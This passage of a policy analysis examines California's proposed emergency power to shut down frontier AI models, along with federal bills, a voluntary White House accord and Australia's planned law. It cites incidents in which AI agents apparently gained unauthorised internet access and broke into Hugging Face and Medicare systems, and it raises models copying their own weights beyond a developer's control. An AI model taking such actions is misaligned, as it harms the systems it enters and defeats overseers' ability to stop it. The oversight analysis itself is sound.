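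Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. If cutting off an agent's internet access were enough, they couldn't shut down the whole model. Cal OES would investigate after every order and update its safety guidance.

In the hospital example, the duty officer's colleagues could therefore order the developer to disconnect the agent that Friday night, and a judge could hear the company's objections on Monday. If the officials were wrong, the company would lose a weekend of research, whereas under the present rules the hospital remains at risk while the lawyers prepare.

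These recommendations are not law and need the Legislature's approval. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly after taking office in January. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, urged Newsom not to wait and to call a special session or use his existing powers, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). That account draws on the Governor's own announcements and quotes only supporters. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer told CalMatters that the company was encouraged by the progress on issues like independent evaluation, which is not an endorsement of the shutdown power.

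### Could officials judge in time?

Terms like "imminent" and "serious risk" leave the official on duty to decide what qualifies. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for risk managers, objects that such terms call for judgement and can't be measured. It advises companies to write down observable triggers, such as a model acting outside its test environment. The state could do the same with a trigger such as "The agent has entered a hospital's network and the developer has not stopped it within an hour", which is much easier to check than a serious risk of losing human control.

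The evidence requirement may also be too strict for small interventions. Suppose that shutting down a popular AI service for a day would cost its users $50 million, and that an attack would do $1 billion of damage, the level in California's definition of catastrophic risk. By the earlier formula for stopping a run, a shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of an attack exceeds 50 / 1,050, or about 5%. If officials only cut off the model's tools, at a cost of $5 million, the threshold falls to about 0.5%. Few people would call a 5% chance "compelling evidence", let alone 0.5%.

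There are good reasons to require stronger evidence than this calculation implies. Almost any order looks worthwhile if the imagined catastrophe is large enough, and an ambitious official could use the power to punish an unpopular company. Patients may also depend on a service that officials are about to shut down. A sensible rule would accept weaker evidence for a short, narrow order and require much stronger evidence for a complete or lengthy shutdown.

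A more serious problem is that orders may come too late. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, according to the complaint. Even if a developer discovered such an attack as it began, most of it could be over before the 48-hour deadline for reporting it. OpenAI realised that its agents were involved only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. If the new rules had applied, its report would have been due on 22 July, too late for an emergency order to stop the attack. An order could still have affected later tests, since one more version of the main model was running until 29 July.

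The power would have been more useful before the attack. If someone had reported the agents' unauthorised internet access in late May, officials could have ordered OpenAI to keep those tests offline until it understood the cause. But they might not have considered the threat catastrophic or imminent then, in which case they couldn't have met the proposed standard. An intermediate power to demand an explanation within two days, and to order a pause if none arrived, would suit such cases better.

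Officials would also need people who can read an agent's logs. A state agency would want several of them on call at night, but it can't pay as much as a frontier laboratory. Licensed auditors who already worked inside the laboratory could help. They would know the model, so they could tell the state during the emergency whether the developer's account was plausible.

### Models that run on somebody else's servers

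An order to a developer works only if the developer can switch off the model. The agency conceded that models already running on independent servers would be hard to disable, and it called a full shutdown a last resort.

If the developer runs a model in its own data centres, its staff can carry out a shutdown order. If it rents computers from a cloud company, the two have to cooperate, so shutdown procedures should involve cloud providers. But once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can run a copy. Even if the state persuaded hosting companies to remove 95% of 100,000 downloaded copies, 5,000 would remain, and people with harmful plans are the least likely to delete theirs.

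Ordering a developer to shut down a model doesn't stop copies that the developer doesn't control, whether the weights were published, stolen, or copied to another server by the model itself. A shutdown power is therefore most useful while the developer still has the only copy. For open-weight models, the state would do better to require tests before publication, since it can't do much afterwards.

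A developer's managers and engineers who work in California can obey an order from the state even if the model is running in another state. Thirty-two of the world's top 50 AI companies were based in California in 2025, according to Fortune. A court would still have to decide how far the state may interfere with computers and customers elsewhere, and the order would have little effect on a developer in China.

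### Washington's bills and voluntary promises

Congress is considering similar proposals. On 19 November, Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require incident reports and let the federal government stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. According to Bureau of AI, an updated version of the FRONTIER Act would create an Office of AI Security and extend incident reporting to deception and critical infrastructure.

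The FRONTIER Act update would also introduce civil penalties for near misses. These could backfire if companies are fined for having a near miss, because that would encourage them to call it something else. A fine for hiding a near miss would encourage reporting.

Congress may struggle to find the votes for mandatory incident reporting and "kill switches". Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November elections, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. If all of them supported a bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a presidential veto, they would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks both measures might have that much support, though he is less sure of this than of support for protecting model weights from theft.

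President Trump has preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, he and the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. A board committee could help warnings reach directors, but the accord is nonbinding, so the government can't use it to fine a company that ignores it or to stop a model.

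The United States and China have also agreed to talk about AI incidents. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on 25 September, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could help if an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power station, because Chinese officials might otherwise mistake the break-in for a military attack. But the US government can only pass on what it knows, and no general federal law requires the company to report the break-in to it.

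### Australia's planned law

Australia wants to rely less on developers' goodwill. According to Head Topics, the government plans mandatory safety standards with criminal penalties, and some protection from penalties for companies that report in time. So far, it has agreed only to consider making those reports mandatory.

The plan would be much stronger with a reporting duty. In the Medicare case, Australia's main problem was that it didn't know about the agent for 83 days, and a penalty for unsafe testing doesn't help Services Australia identify which server to disconnect. A duty to notify the server's owner would also be easier to apply than a safety standard, because a court would only have to establish when OpenAI knew of the breach and when it sent a warning.

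Enforcing either rule against a foreign developer could be slow. OpenAI has an Australian office and Australian customers, so it has reasons to pay a fine, but a criminal case against an executive in San Francisco would probably require help from the US government. In an emergency, Australia may find it more useful to have a direct phone line to each developer's security team and a written promise that whoever answers can stop an agent without asking anyone else.
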